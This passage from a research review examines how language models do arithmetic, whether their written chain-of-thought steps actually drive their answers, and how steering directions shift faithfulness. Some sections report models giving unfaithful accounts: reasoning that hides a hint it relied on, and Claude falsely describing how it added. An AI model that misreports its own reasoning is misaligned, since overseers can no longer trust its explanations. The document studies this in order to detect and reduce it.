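to the residual stream, where **g** and **u** are two vectors that read from the input, **d** is the neuron's output vector, and SiLU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes large negative ones towards zero. Adding two angles requires products, and this design supplies them. On questions about hours, 17 of the 28 neurons used one vector mainly to read the starting time and the other mainly to read the interval.

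One neuron responded both to starting times that are multiples of 5 and to intervals that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 5. This looks like the entry 0 + 1 = 1 in a small addition table for remainders. But the combined output of neurons with the same period points to roughly the right position on the circle. So a small lookup table and a rotation may be two descriptions of the same neurons.

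The researchers explain the addition much better than the steps before and after it. They didn't analyse how the model turns 14 into February, and they acknowledge that they don't understand how Llama numbers the weekdays. When they swapped information between weekdays and plain sums, the results made sense only if Monday counted as 5. But when they steered the model with the circles, the most consistent results came from counting Saturday as 0, which makes Monday 2. They studied only one model, and only questions that count forwards.

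### A sum hidden in a date

Claude 3.5 Haiku also reuses its addition features in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the 6 + 9 feature with the 9 + 9 feature, Claude's predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. If Claude had retrieved the year from memory, the swap probably wouldn't have moved it by exactly three. They describe their case studies as existence proofs, so the example doesn't show how often Claude adds in this way.

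### One adder for numbers and variables

Tracing every step from input to answer is hard in a model with billions of parameters, so Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026), in *Assign and Add*, trained a transformer with only two layers, one attention head in each and a single MLP at the end. Its task was addition modulo 59, in which numbers return to 0 after 58, so 58 + 3 is 2. Some problems gave both numbers directly, while others used letters defined in the prompt, as in "c = 1, b = 17, a = 42, b + 19 = ?", where the answer is 36.

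The researchers left about 30 per cent of number pairs out of training. If they excluded 1 and 3, for example, the model never saw "1 + 3" or "c + 3" with c equal to 1. It still solved 99.4 per cent of problems with excluded pairs, so it must have learned a rule rather than a list of answers.

It does this in three steps:

1. In the first layer, each number in a definition attends to the letter before it, so the vector at 17 records that it belongs to b. The last token attends to the two items to be added.
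2. In the second layer, the last token attends to the number whose letter matches, and copies 17 from it. If the problem gave the number directly, it copies that number instead.
3. The MLP adds the two numbers.

The model had only one MLP and few other places to do the addition, but it could still have used some neurons for letters and others for plain numbers. To check, Exoo and colleagues compared the vectors entering the MLP. The vector for a sum written with letters was nearly identical to the vector for the same sum written with numbers, so the MLP must have processed both in much the same way. The second layer's copying weights, the MLP and the output weights were enough on their own to give the right answer for 99.94 per cent of all pairs.

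In roughly the first 5,000 steps of training, the model learned to add numbers given directly. The ability to retrieve numbers represented by letters appeared rather suddenly between steps 5,300 and 5,400. Being able to add was not enough for the model to add variables, because it still had to learn to retrieve their values. In separate training runs, the model needed roughly one problem with two letters for every five with none to learn to handle two-letter problems in general.

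The prompt defines the letters each time, so they aren't stored facts. The experiment shows that a model can use one adder for inputs from two sources, but not that a large model sends facts from memory to its adder in the same way. The small model also adds modulo 59 in one step, while Llama seems to find an ordinary sum and convert it afterwards.

### Writing down the intermediate results

Llama has to finish the sum before its last layer so that the remaining layers can convert the result to a month. A model that writes out its work can instead write "August is month 8", then "8 + 6 = 14", and read each result back as text. Because it runs all its layers again for every token, it can use the answer to one step as the input to the next, much as two-hop retrieval uses Texas to find Austin.

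*LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models use the steps they write or work out the answer first. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought.) A typical problem was "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?", and three worked examples showed the model how to write the solution. The model had to write "B = 5" and "A = 1 + 5" before "A = 6". All the values were single digits, and the models solved nearly all the problems.

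The researchers trained linear probes to read the values of A and B at every token and layer. Before Qwen2.5-7B started writing its solution, the best probe read B correctly 50.5 per cent of the time and A only 17.9 per cent. Once the model was writing, probes could read both values with at least 97 per cent accuracy. In all nine models tested on this type of problem, each value first became reliably readable in the equation where the model was about to write it.

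These models can surely add 2 and 3 without writing anything, so the low score for B suggests that they don't calculate everything they could as they read. They also seem to skip sums that the problem doesn't require. When the researchers added an irrelevant equation, such as C = 4 + 5, the probes never scored above 44 per cent for C. However, a linear probe can miss information that a model holds in a more complicated form.

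Kudo and colleagues tested what caused the answer by replacing the model's internal values at one equation with those from a different problem, four layers at a time. In Qwen2.5-7B, replacing values in the written solution often changed the final answer to that of the other problem, but replacing those in the original question had little effect. The answer depended mainly on the latest equation that stated the relevant information. For example, replacing the values at "B = 2 + 3" in the question hardly affected whether the model wrote 5 after "B =", because the model had already copied "2 + 3" into its solution. In other model families, this choice depended slightly more on the question.

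Kudo and colleagues conclude that the written steps are faithful to the model's calculation, at least in this controlled setting. This is consistent with Claude falsely claiming to have carried the 1 in 36 + 59, because Claude was explaining how it did a single addition, while these models wrote down a series of results. "B = 2 + 3, B = 5" doesn't explain how the model got from one equation to the next. A solution can accurately show which results the model used without revealing whether it looked up each sum or calculated it.

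In the causal test, the researchers replaced the internal values but kept the rest of the written solution fixed, so the model could still read the correct text. The results therefore show only that the final answer depends on the steps once the model has written them. The researchers did not study what led it to write those steps.

Questions that need only knowledge may be different. Kudo and colleagues contrast their results with a 2025 study by Kyle Cox, who could predict a model's answers to sports questions from its internal state before it had written any reasoning. The same approach worked poorly on a logical deduction task. If a model can retrieve an answer in one pass, the answer depends less on the steps it writes afterwards.

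### Corrupting the steps

Another way to test whether a model relies on its reasoning is to put a mistake in the text. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, did this with three kinds of problem:

- **Brackets.** The model finds the next closing bracket in a sequence and keeps track of how many are open. A corrupted step gives the wrong number.
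- **Logic.** The model applies rules about invented creatures, such as "Every wumpus is a zumpus". The corrupted version says "No wumpus is a zumpus".
- **Grade-school arithmetic.** The model solves GSM8K word problems. A corrupted step might say that 15 × 2 is 32.

They corrupted one step, removed all the later ones, and measured how much the model's preference for the right answer fell. If *m* is the gap in logits between the right answer and the strongest wrong one, the score is

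$$100 \times \frac{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}{|m_{\text{clean}}|}$$

A fall from 4 to 1 scores 75. A rise from 4 to 6 scores −50, meaning that the corruption made the model more confident in the right answer. These were the average scores:

| Model | Brackets | Logic | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.0 | 20.6 | 96.7 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 9.5 | 84.3 | 96.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 12.5 | −52.5 | 61.5 |

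(The paper's appendix gives slightly different figures for brackets, with Llama's as low as 0.6.)

Scores for arithmetic were high in all three models, but scores for logic varied greatly. Ye and colleagues interpret Gemma's negative score as a sign that the model had already computed the answer and that its written reasoning interfered. That is possible, but the logic questions have only two possible answers, so a false step could also push a model towards the right one by chance.

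The high scores for arithmetic are less informative than they look because the researchers corrupted 15 × 2 and also removed the later steps that would have used the result. A model unaffected by the error might still become less confident because it had to do the remaining calculations without writing them out. Ye and colleagues acknowledge a related problem with low scores, which could mean that the earlier steps were already enough to give the answer. Removing the later steps without corrupting anything would show how much of the effect comes from the missing text.

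They also report a "reasoning horizon" 70 to 85 per cent of the way through the steps, after which further steps have little effect or a negative one. Their own figures are less regular, with the most influential step ranging from the fifth of eight for DeepSeek on arithmetic to the last of sixteen for both Llama and DeepSeek on logic.

None of the three tasks depends mainly on stored facts, so the experiment can't show whether written steps matter more for calculation than for fact retrieval. Its results are consistent with Kudo and colleagues' finding that models usually rely on their written steps when they have several calculations to do.

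### A shared calculator fed by retrieval

The month experiments suggest a structure that is neither fully shared nor fully separate. Llama gets a number for August, adds 6 to it with the neurons it also uses for plain sums, and converts the result into a month. The adder is shared, but the knowledge of the months is not needed for "6 + 8 =". If this is right, different kinds of damage should have different effects:

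| Damage | "6 + 8 =" | "The eighth month is" | "Six months after August is" |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the adder | Fails | Survives | Fails |
| To the order of the months | Survives | Fails | Fails |

A researcher who tested only the first two prompts would correctly find a double dissociation, but might conclude that calculation and fact retrieval use separate circuits and would miss the component shared by the first and third prompts. Feucht and colleagues' ablation covers only two of the six entries: how damaging the adder affects plain sums and how it affects month questions. They didn't test whether the model could still name the eighth month, or the capital of France, with the 28 neurons switched off.

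A circuit for month questions has to include an adder, so it should also do reasonably well on small sums, but a circuit for plain sums should fail on month questions because it wouldn't include the order of the months. Cross-task faithfulness could reveal this difference, which intersection over union would hide. Transfer from month questions to sums would probably still be incomplete, because only 16 of the 28 neurons met the researchers' standard for months.

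It is less clear whether the model gets 8 from "August" the way it gets Paris from "France". The timing is similar. Information about the starting month stays at that month's token until about layer 17, when attention appears to carry it to the last token. But a month's place in the year may be a basic part of how the model represents the word, rather than something it has to retrieve separately.

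A better test would use a number that the model clearly has to retrieve, as in "the number of keys on a piano plus six", which requires the stored fact that a piano has 88 keys. If switching off the 28 neurons made the model fail at both this problem and "88 + 6 =" but left it able to say how many keys a piano has, the adder would be taking its input from factual memory without being part of it.

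## Do directions found on factual questions also steer arithmetic?

Llama appears to use the same neurons for plain sums and for questions about months. Facts and arithmetic could also share an earlier mechanism, for example one that controls which information the model uses, or whether it recalls an answer or works one out. If researchers found such a mechanism using only factual questions, changing it should also affect arithmetic.

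In the closest test, a direction that controlled whether Llama answered from a supplied statement or a stored fact also steered its answers to small sums, though less reliably. On sums, the direction mostly seems to determine which numbers the model calculates with, so the result doesn't show that the same components produce both kinds of answer.

### Adding a direction or setting a position

Researchers often find a direction by taking the difference of means between two sets of prompts, *A* and *B*. If **h**(*x*) is the residual stream vector for prompt *x* at one layer, usually at the last token, the direction is

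$$\mathbf{r} = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{x \in A}\mathbf{h}(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B}\mathbf{h}(x)$$

If the average vector is (5, 2) for *A* and (2, 2) for *B*, the direction is (3, 0). To steer the model, they add a multiple of the direction while it runs:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \alpha\,\mathbf{r}$$

A positive α pushes the model towards its usual state on the prompts in *A*, and a negative α pushes it towards *B*.

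Adding a direction moves every vector by the same amount, wherever it started. A researcher can instead set the vector's position along the direction. If **u** is a vector of length 1 that points along it, the current position is **u** · **h**, and the following formula changes that position to *c*:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{u} + c\,\mathbf{u}$$

If **u** = (1, 0) and *c* = 6, the vectors (2, 7) and (5, 7) both become (6, 7), whereas adding 4**u** would give (6, 7) and (9, 7). Setting *c* to 0 is one way to ablate the direction. For any *c*, this method erases whatever the prompt contributed along **u**.

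### A direction for recall and reasoning

In *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) looked for a direction that separates questions requiring reasoning from questions requiring memory. They used GPT-4o to rate each MMLU-Pro question from 0 (memory) to 1 (reasoning), and split the questions at 0.5. The memory set also included PopQA and humanities questions from C-Eval, a Chinese test. The reasoning set also included GSM8K and its multilingual version, MGSM.

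The difference of means separated the two sides in Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Mistral 7B and OLMo 2 7B. The separation was gradual. In Llama, a question's position along the direction had a rank correlation of 0.84 with GPT-4o's rating, and programming problems, which plausibly need both memory and reasoning, fell near the boundary.

The researchers then steered each model towards reasoning on the reasoning questions and towards memory on the others. These are four of the six sets of results, with accuracy before and after steering:

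| Model | PopQA | MMLU-Pro, memory | GSM8K | MMLU-Pro, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 33.4 → 35.6% | 41.1 → 48.3% | 49.0 → 53.1% | 24.2 → 33.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 29.2 → 30.3% | 37.5 → 50.1% | 61.9 → 63.5% | 29.2 → 44.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 30.1 → 30.9% | 37.8 → 43.6% | 35.1 → 36.2% | 20.8 → 21.7% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 19.2 → 20.1% | 19.4 → 25.0% | 11.5 → 12.3% | 11.3 → 16.5% |

The gains on PopQA and GSM8K, the two tests closest to fact retrieval and arithmetic, were small. Most of the large gains came on MMLU-Pro. These were base models, which haven't been trained to follow instructions, so steering might have produced some of those gains by helping them give multiple-choice answers in the expected form.

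Varying the strength of steering was more informative. GSM-Symbolic contains 50 versions of each of 100 GSM8K problems, with the numbers and other details changed. Steering the models away from reasoning hurt their performance more on GSM-Symbolic than on GSM8K, and steering them only slightly away improved their GSM8K performance a little. Hong and colleagues suggest that the models had seen some GSM8K problems in training and were partly answering from memory. On the memory half of MMLU-Pro, accuracy rose steadily as the models were steered further from reasoning.

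Hong and colleagues classify arithmetic as reasoning and give (5 + 2) × 3 as an example of a reasoning question. GSM8K problems did fall on the reasoning side of the direction, but the researchers had already labeled them as reasoning, and none of the six datasets consists of bare arithmetic problems. A model might be in its "reasoning" state because it is planning a solution, and still retrieve the answer to 6 + 9 from memory.

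The steering results also can't show that a factual direction transfers to arithmetic. The researchers used both factual and arithmetic questions to find the direction, and they steered opposite ways along it to improve the two kinds of answer.

### Does the direction survive further training?

After further training, a model might still distinguish recall from reasoning but represent the distinction along a different direction. Nabi (2026) tested this in *Beyond Fixed Directions* using Qwen3-0.6B, a 28-layer model, and a public version of it further trained with GRPO. GRPO is a reinforcement-learning method that compares several answers to the same problem and favours the better ones.

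The test used 200 mathematical problems and 200 factual questions, with similar distributions of length. In both versions of the model, a linear probe separated the two groups almost perfectly, but the difference-of-means direction changed between versions. The average cosine similarity between the old and new directions was 0.453, an angle of about 63 degrees. They were still related, since two random directions in 1,024 dimensions would usually have a cosine within 0.06 of zero. But a push along the old direction would move the model only 45 per cent as far along the new one. Nabi didn't test steering, so the practical effect is unknown.

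The study also suggests that the direction may simply track vocabulary. A classifier given only which words each question contained sorted the questions with 96 per cent accuracy, compared with 99.75 per cent for the best single direction. Mathematical problems and trivia questions use different words, so a direction that tracked vocabulary would separate them very well.

This problem is less likely to affect Hong and colleagues' direction, because it separated questions in different formats, subjects and languages, and steering with it changed performance. But a direction that changes performance could still represent the type of question rather than the method the model uses to answer it.

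### Choosing between a passage and a stored fact

In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) gave a model a false statement, such as "The capital of France is London", and asked for the capital of France. They instructed the model either to ignore the statement, which made "Paris" the correct answer, or to rely only on it, which made "London" correct.

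They scored each question by *pair accuracy*, which gives credit only if the model follows both instructions correctly. For *N* questions, it is

$$\text{pair accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\text{context answer right}]_i \times \mathbb{1}[\text{stored answer right}]_i$$

where each indicator is 1 if the model gave that answer when told to, and 0 otherwise. A model that always answers "Paris" scores zero, since it gets only half of each pair right.

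The factual questions covered 23 relations, such as a country's capital or a product's maker, and each came with a paragraph that supported a false answer. The researchers trained an instruction-following version of Llama 3.1 8B on 2,048 of these examples, changing only its attention weights. They then looked for the place where the instruction took effect:

1. They ran the model on two prompts that were identical except for the instruction, and copied attention outputs at the last token from one run to the other. Copying layers 12 to 16 reliably reversed the model's choice.
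2. The answer from the passage didn't become probable until after layer 24. Layers 12 to 16 therefore seemed to carry the choice of source, not the answer itself.
3. They looked for one direction after layer 16 that held this choice, using a version of distributed alignment search, the method behind the month experiments.

To test the direction, the researchers removed the instruction from the prompt and set the position along the direction to 6 to make the model answer from the passage, or to −6 to make it answer from stored knowledge. Pair accuracy was 83 per cent, compared with 95 per cent with written instructions. Setting this one value in one layer could therefore reproduce most of the instruction's effect.

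The direction also worked in some related models. The ordinary instruction-following Llama, without this extra training, scored 73 per cent with steering, well above its score with written instructions. The base model did very well with steering when the prompt included ten solved examples, but scored 0 per cent without them. Steering had little effect in a base model trained on the task. The researchers suggest that this model's weights had moved furthest from those of the model in which they found the direction.

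Versions of Llama that did better on the task tended to place the two instructions further apart along the direction (correlation of 0.908). The researchers found similar directions in Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B. The ordinary models evidently had this mechanism already, since a direction created by the extra training would be unlikely to work in a model without that training.

### When 5 equals 9

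Minder and colleagues then tested the same direction on arithmetic problems with two operations and numbers from 0 to 9. Each problem came with a false equation as context. For example, if the context is "5 = 9" and the problem is (5 + 1) / 2, a model that ignores the context should answer 3, while one that follows it should answer (9 + 1) / 2 = 5.

The researchers had found the direction using only factual conflicts. These are its approximate pair accuracies on arithmetic:

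| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Written instructions | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-following, trained on factual conflicts | 53% | 37% |
| Base, with ten factual examples in the prompt | 12% | 35% |
| Instruction-following, with no extra training or examples | 31% | 41% |

These scores are lower than those for facts, but they are good evidence that the direction affects arithmetic. The steered model received the same prompt both times and always chose its most probable token, so only the change in position could have changed its answer. A direction with no effect would have scored zero, and choosing digits at random would have scored about 1 per cent.

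The table doesn't show how much of the shortfall is due to the direction. The model could fail a pair because steering didn't change its choice, because the model didn't substitute 9 for 5, or because it calculated wrongly. Occasional mistakes also lower pair accuracy sharply, since both answers in a pair must be right. A model that got each answer right 64 per cent of the time, independently, would score only 41 per cent.

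In the model trained on factual conflicts, steering scored about 87 per cent as high as written instructions on facts (83 / 95) but only about 70 per cent as high on arithmetic (37 / 53). This suggests that the direction itself works less well on arithmetic. In the other two versions, however, steering scored higher than the written instructions, so the models' difficulty with those instructions was probably the larger problem.

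Minder and colleagues report that the models were better at following the context when they could copy the answer from it. Some contexts gave a false result for the whole problem, such as "(5 + 1) / 2 = 7", so the model only had to repeat the 7. Others gave a false result for one part, such as "5 + 1 = 8", so the model had to divide 8 by 2. The overall scores may therefore overstate how well the direction controls calculation, because in the first kind of problem the direction switches the model between calculating and copying.

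The difficulty also arises without numbers. The researchers used passages that gave the false answer indirectly, by stating that London is the capital of France and that Tunis is in the same country as London. To answer "France" when asked which country Tunis was in, a model had to combine the two statements. With written instructions, the model trained on factual conflicts was slightly less accurate on such questions than on direct ones, and the model that had only ten examples was much less accurate. Using the context as a step towards an answer seems harder than copying from it, whether the step involves a fact or a sum.

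The timing of the intervention might also matter. In simple additions, Llama 3 8B has moved the numbers to the last token by about layer 17. Minder and colleagues set the direction after layer 16, so if these problems follow a similar schedule, the model may already have moved the 5 there by the time steering pushes it toward the 9. They didn't test this, and a problem with two operations and a false equation could well take longer to process.

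### One setting, different mechanisms

The four answers in these examples come from three different operations:

| Setting | Capital of France, given "London" | (5 + 1) / 2, given "5 = 9" |
|---|---|---|
| Stored knowledge | "Paris", by retrieval | 3, by calculation |
| Context | "London", by copying | 5, by calculation |

On the factual question, the direction determines whether the model retrieves an answer or copies one. On the sum, it determines whether the model starts with 5 or 9, and the model has to calculate either way unless it has memorised the result. The direction therefore controls the source of the information, rather than switching the model between fact retrieval and calculation.

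The answers also seem to come from different parts of the model. On factual questions, Minder and colleagues could replace one stored answer with another by copying attention outputs at the last token in seven layers, 13 to 18 and 24. The new answer reached a probability of 86 per cent near the end of the model. Copying the MLP outputs in every layer at that token raised it to at most 54 per cent. In arithmetic, the result comes mainly from late MLPs at the last token. If the steered sums also use these MLPs, the same direction influences both a process that relies mainly on attention at the last token and one that relies mainly on MLPs there.

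A researcher could check this in Llama 3.1 8B, where Feucht and colleagues found 28 neurons that matter for addition. With those neurons switched off, setting the direction should still switch the model's answer between "Paris" and "London", but on the arithmetic question the model should often produce neither 3 nor 5. The two tasks would then share a selector but use different mechanisms to produce the answer.

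The direction that Hong and colleagues found may also be a selector, signaling to later layers that a question calls for worked steps while different components carry out the arithmetic, the logic or the science. Neither study established whether the model has one general setting for each choice or several related ones with similar directions, and neither measured chain-of-thought faithfulness.

### Beyond conflicts between facts

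In *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a direction found on simple factual conflicts would work on a wider range of tasks. They used no instructions about which source to trust. To find the direction, they compared a plain question with the same question after a false passage and took the difference of means at the last token. Adding this difference pushed models towards stored answers, and subtracting it pushed them towards the passage.

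On one test of factual conflicts, steering raised the share of stored answers from 33.7 to 56.8 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B and from 32.8 to 80.9 per cent in Gemma 2 9B. Minder and colleagues' method reached 53.5 and 58.6 per cent on the same test. Directions transferred unevenly between sets of factual questions. In Llama, a direction from the first test raised the share from 15.8 to 83.9 per cent on one other set, but only from 35.7 to 38.9 per cent on another.

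The researchers then used the direction on tasks that needed information from the prompt, often without any direct conflict with a stored fact. These are some of the scores for Llama:

| Task | Unsteered | Steered towards the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Answering from documents with false information (RGB) | 62.0% | 82.0% |
| Answering from realistic search results (CRAG) | 23.7% | 25.8% |
| Recalling details of a long conversation (LoCoMo) | 8.5% | 13.2% |
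| Following rules about the form of an answer (IFEval) | 33.6% | 35.0% |

The largest gain came on the task that most resembled the original conflicts. Rule following improved by only 1.3 to 4.3 points on IFEval across the four models tested, and for three of them the gain was not much larger than the reported spread in scores. These results suggest that the preference for information in the prompt extends somewhat beyond factual questions. None of the twelve benchmarks tests arithmetic, so the study provides no direct evidence about the result on (5 + 1) / 2.

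Lou and colleagues repeated their comparison with passages that agreed with the stored answer, and then with irrelevant passages. The resulting directions were very similar to the original, with cosines of about 0.88 to 0.90, and were also quite effective. On the second set of factual questions, the original direction raised the share of stored answers from 15.9 to 86.5 per cent, and the direction from irrelevant passages raised it to 74.0 per cent. Lou and colleagues conclude that the original direction reflects more than sensitivity to context, because the conflicting passages used to find it had the strongest effect. But much of the direction could still represent whether the prompt contains a passage.

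Steering also lowered accuracy on questions without a passage, where the model had nothing to choose between. It had answered these questions perfectly before steering, but its accuracy fell to between 80.8 and 98.0 per cent, depending on the test and which way the model was pushed. A similar fall on plain sums would therefore be weak evidence that arithmetic uses the direction. The switch from 3 to 5 is much better evidence, since general disruption would rarely produce the one answer that follows from the false equation.

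### Does a probe for true facts recognise a correct sum?

A truthfulness probe uses a model's internal vectors to predict whether a statement is true or whether the model's own answer is correct. If models represented truth the same way for every subject, a probe trained on statements about capitals should also distinguish "36 + 59 = 95" from "36 + 59 = 94".

Early results on transfer between subjects were mixed. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that directions for truth could generalise across datasets and change a model's output. Hadas Orgad and colleagues reported in 2024 that probes trained to detect a model's errors on one dataset often failed on others, in tests that included mathematics as well as factual questions. They concluded that models encode truthfulness in several ways. However, the two groups measured different things. A model can represent "Paris is the capital of France"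 as true when it reads the statement without representing whether its own next answer will be right.

If a probe trained on factual questions failed on sums, the failure would be hard to interpret. To recognise that 36 + 59 = 94 is false, the model has to work out the sum or recall the answer, and it might do neither when it only reads the equation. The probe would then fail because the information is missing, even if the model used the same direction for truth in both subjects. Researchers should therefore test the probe on sums the model can solve, at a token where the model could already have compared its own result with the one given.

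Successful transfer might also have a simpler explanation. True statements about familiar subjects tend to be more common in text than false ones, and correct sums tend to be more common than incorrect ones, so a probe that detected how expected a statement was would do well on both. Large sums would help to test this, since a model is unlikely to have seen either 4,817 + 2,396 = 7,213 or the same equation with 7,214. If the probe still picked out the correct one, the model would probably have calculated the sum and represented the equation as correct along the same direction it uses for facts.

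## What would it show if a faithfulness direction failed on arithmetic?

Suppose researchers found a direction that made a model's written reasoning more faithful on factual questions, but adding it while the model did sums changed nothing. That result would not by itself show that the model handles facts and sums with separate circuits.

None of the studies discussed below reports a faithfulness direction that failed only on arithmetic. In the closest experiment, one direction had no effect on either arithmetic or general knowledge. If a direction did fail on arithmetic alone, researchers would first need to rule out several more ordinary explanations.

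The direction that Minder and colleagues found using factual conflicts also affects arithmetic, so a faithfulness direction won't necessarily fail there. But their direction controls context faithfulness, while the experiments below mostly concern chain-of-thought faithfulness. This is harder to measure because researchers rarely know exactly how a model reached its answer.

### One direction, no effect on either task

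In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) tested whether a model's written steps constrain its answer. They took questions that Gemma 2 9B had answered correctly in at least three steps, put a mistake into one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. For example, if a step said that someone with 5 apples buys 3 more, making 8, the altered step might say that she buys 7 more, making 12. The model could ignore the mistake and continue with 8, point it out and correct it, or carry it through to a wrong answer.

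The share of mistakes that the model carried through varied greatly:

| Questions | Type of mistake | Carried through |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K word problems | Changed number or operator | 3.9% |
| GSM8K word problems | Misleading statement in words | 6.5% |
| MMLU general knowledge | Misleading statement in words | 22.3% |
| Multi-step arithmetic | Misleading statement in words | 18.6% |
| Multi-step arithmetic | Changed number or operator | 64.5% |

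When the numbers are changed, the two arithmetic tests differ from each other far more than GSM8K differs from MMLU. Jia and Mu attribute most of the variation to how difficult the questions are for the model. Someone comparing easy sums with hard factual questions could therefore mistake a difference in difficulty for a difference between calculation and recall.

Corrupted steps had a large effect on GSM8K problems in Ye and colleagues' study, where the models couldn't write new steps before answering. Jia and Mu let Gemma keep writing, so it could redo the calculation.

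Jia and Mu found a direction by training a linear probe at layer 21 to distinguish continuations that carried the mistake through from those that didn't. They then added this direction at 11 strengths, including zero, to 198 examples, 66 of each type of behaviour. On examples where the model had ignored the mistake, it never went wrong in 726 attempts. On those where it had carried the mistake through, it still went wrong 88 to 97 per cent of the time, and a random direction gave much the same results. Trying nine different layers on another set of examples didn't work either.

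The test that compared arithmetic with general knowledge used about 100 examples each from GSM8K and MMLU. The error rate was zero on both, with or without steering. In most of these examples the model had already ignored the mistake, so steering it away from error couldn't lower the rate. Steering it towards error could have raised the rate, but didn't on either dataset. Since steering changed neither result, the test can't show that the two tasks depend on different mechanisms.

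### What has faithfulness steering achieved?

Other researchers have had more success, though the effects are often small. In *NeuroFaith*, Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2026) studied how models explain their answers to two-hop questions. When asked for the home country of the director of *Persona*, a model should answer "Sweden" and explain that Ingmar Bergman directed the film. The researchers counted the explanation as faithful if they could detect the person the explanation named in the model's internal vectors while the model processed the question. A model that went straight from *Persona* to Sweden would fail this test, even if its explanation was true.

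One faithfulness direction is the difference between the mean activations for faithful and unfaithful explanations. Adding it to the residual stream of three Gemma 2 models made between 8.7 and 11.1 per cent of the unfaithful explanations faithful. Subtracting a hallucination direction that other researchers had found did almost as well, at 8.5 to 10.0 per cent. The improvement may therefore not be specific to faithfulness.

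Bhan and colleagues also found faithfulness directions for two other tasks, sorting news articles and sorting legal provisions. These are the strongest cosine similarities they found between the directions at any suitable layer of Gemma 2 27B:

| Tasks compared | Cosine |
|---|---|
| News and legal provisions | 0.49 |
| Two-hop questions and news | 0.28 |
| Two-hop questions and legal provisions | −0.37 |

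Because the last cosine is negative, adding the two-hop direction at that layer would push the model slightly towards its unfaithful state on legal provisions. None of these tasks involves arithmetic, so a direction can fail to transfer for reasons other than calculation. The mismatch may partly reflect differences in how the researchers measured faithfulness. For the two sorting tasks, they checked whether removing a concept from the model's vectors changed the probability of its answer, instead of looking for a name.

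A third approach tests whether models admit to using a hint. Giovanni Maria Occhipinti, Alessandro Abate and Nandi Schoots reported in 2026 that steering could recover up to 46 per cent of cases of unfaithful reasoning, with side effects below 5 per cent. This summary of their results comes from *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Nguyen, Cox and colleagues, 2026), which examines whether such results hold in new settings.

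They gave three models multiple-choice questions with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer. One hint said that a Stanford professor favoured it, and another hid it in metadata. They counted the reasoning as faithful if it mentioned the hint. Steering can make some responses start mentioning the hint and others stop, so the researchers measured the net change:

$$\Delta = \frac{n_{\text{started}} - n_{\text{stopped}}}{n}$$

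Steering can change many responses without making the model more faithful overall. In one test of Gemma 3 12B, 15 per cent of responses started mentioning the hint and about 15 per cent stopped.

Steering reliably helped only Gemma 3 12B, the largest of the three models. These are its results with the professor hint. "Hidden use" is the share of answers matching the hint for which the reasoning didn't mention it:

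| Test | Net change in mentions | Hidden use |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | +26 points | 31 → 5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | +10 points | 33 → 23% |
| GPQA, graduate-level science | +6 points | 39 → 37% |

Nguyen and colleagues then applied directions found with one dataset or hint to the others. A direction's effect depended mainly on where they tested it, not on where they found it. When they transferred a direction between datasets, its effect had a correlation of 0.97 with the effect of the test dataset's own direction, but only 0.22 with its effect on the dataset where they found it. For transfers between hints, the correlations were 0.87 and 0.11.

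The higher correlations are somewhat inflated, because the researchers measured both effects on the same questions. When they used separate halves of the questions, the correlations fell to 0.75 and 0.41, though the extra noise in smaller samples could explain much of that fall. Each setting also had its own steering layer, so the differences between datasets could partly come from the choice of layer.

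Some directions seemed to work only on tests other than the ones they were found on. In Qwen3.5 9B, directions found on MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard had almost no effect on those tests but increased mentions of the hint on GPQA. The evidence for this is thin, because even the direction found on GPQA raised mentions there by only about 5 points across 136 questions, which could easily be chance.

If this pattern holds more widely, a direction found on facts could fail on sums because the model is hard to steer with any direction on those particular sums. A researcher could detect this only by also looking for a direction on the same sums.

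### From a failed direction to separate circuits

The argument from a failed direction to separate circuits has five steps:

1. A direction changes how faithful the model is on factual questions.
2. The same direction doesn't change how faithful it is on sums.
3. If one mechanism controlled faithfulness on both tasks, a direction that acted on it would affect both.
4. Different mechanisms therefore control faithfulness on the two tasks.
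5. The model therefore uses separate circuits to retrieve facts and to calculate.

Step 3 holds only if the experiment on sums could have revealed a shared mechanism. Step 5 also assumes that whatever controls faithfulness is part of the circuit that produces the answer. Either assumption could easily be wrong.

**There may be almost no unfaithful explanations to correct.** A model that can easily add 36 and 59 without a professor's hint has no hidden use of the hint to reveal. If 4 per cent of 200 explanations were unfaithful, and steering corrected about a tenth of them, as it did in the two-hop experiments, the expected improvement would be less than one explanation out of eight. The researcher would probably see no change even if the direction worked as well on sums as on facts.

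How much unfaithful reasoning there is to correct depends on how researchers measure it. In Jia and Mu's experiment, Gemma ignored the altered step in 94.5 per cent of the GSM8K continuations, so there is a lot to correct if reasoning counts as unfaithful whenever the answer doesn't depend on it. But as Jia and Mu point out, a model could ignore an altered step even if its original reasoning accurately described its calculation.

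**The researchers may have steered in the wrong place.** Models seem to do much of their processing of facts and sums at different tokens and layers. Steering at a layer that suits factual questions might come after the model has already worked out the sum. Nguyen and colleagues chose layers ranging from 3 to 41 for Gemma 3 12B, depending on the dataset and the hint. They picked each layer by how well a probe there predicted mentions of the hint, but across the GPQA hints a better probe didn't mean a larger steering effect. Sums might also need stronger steering than factual questions do.

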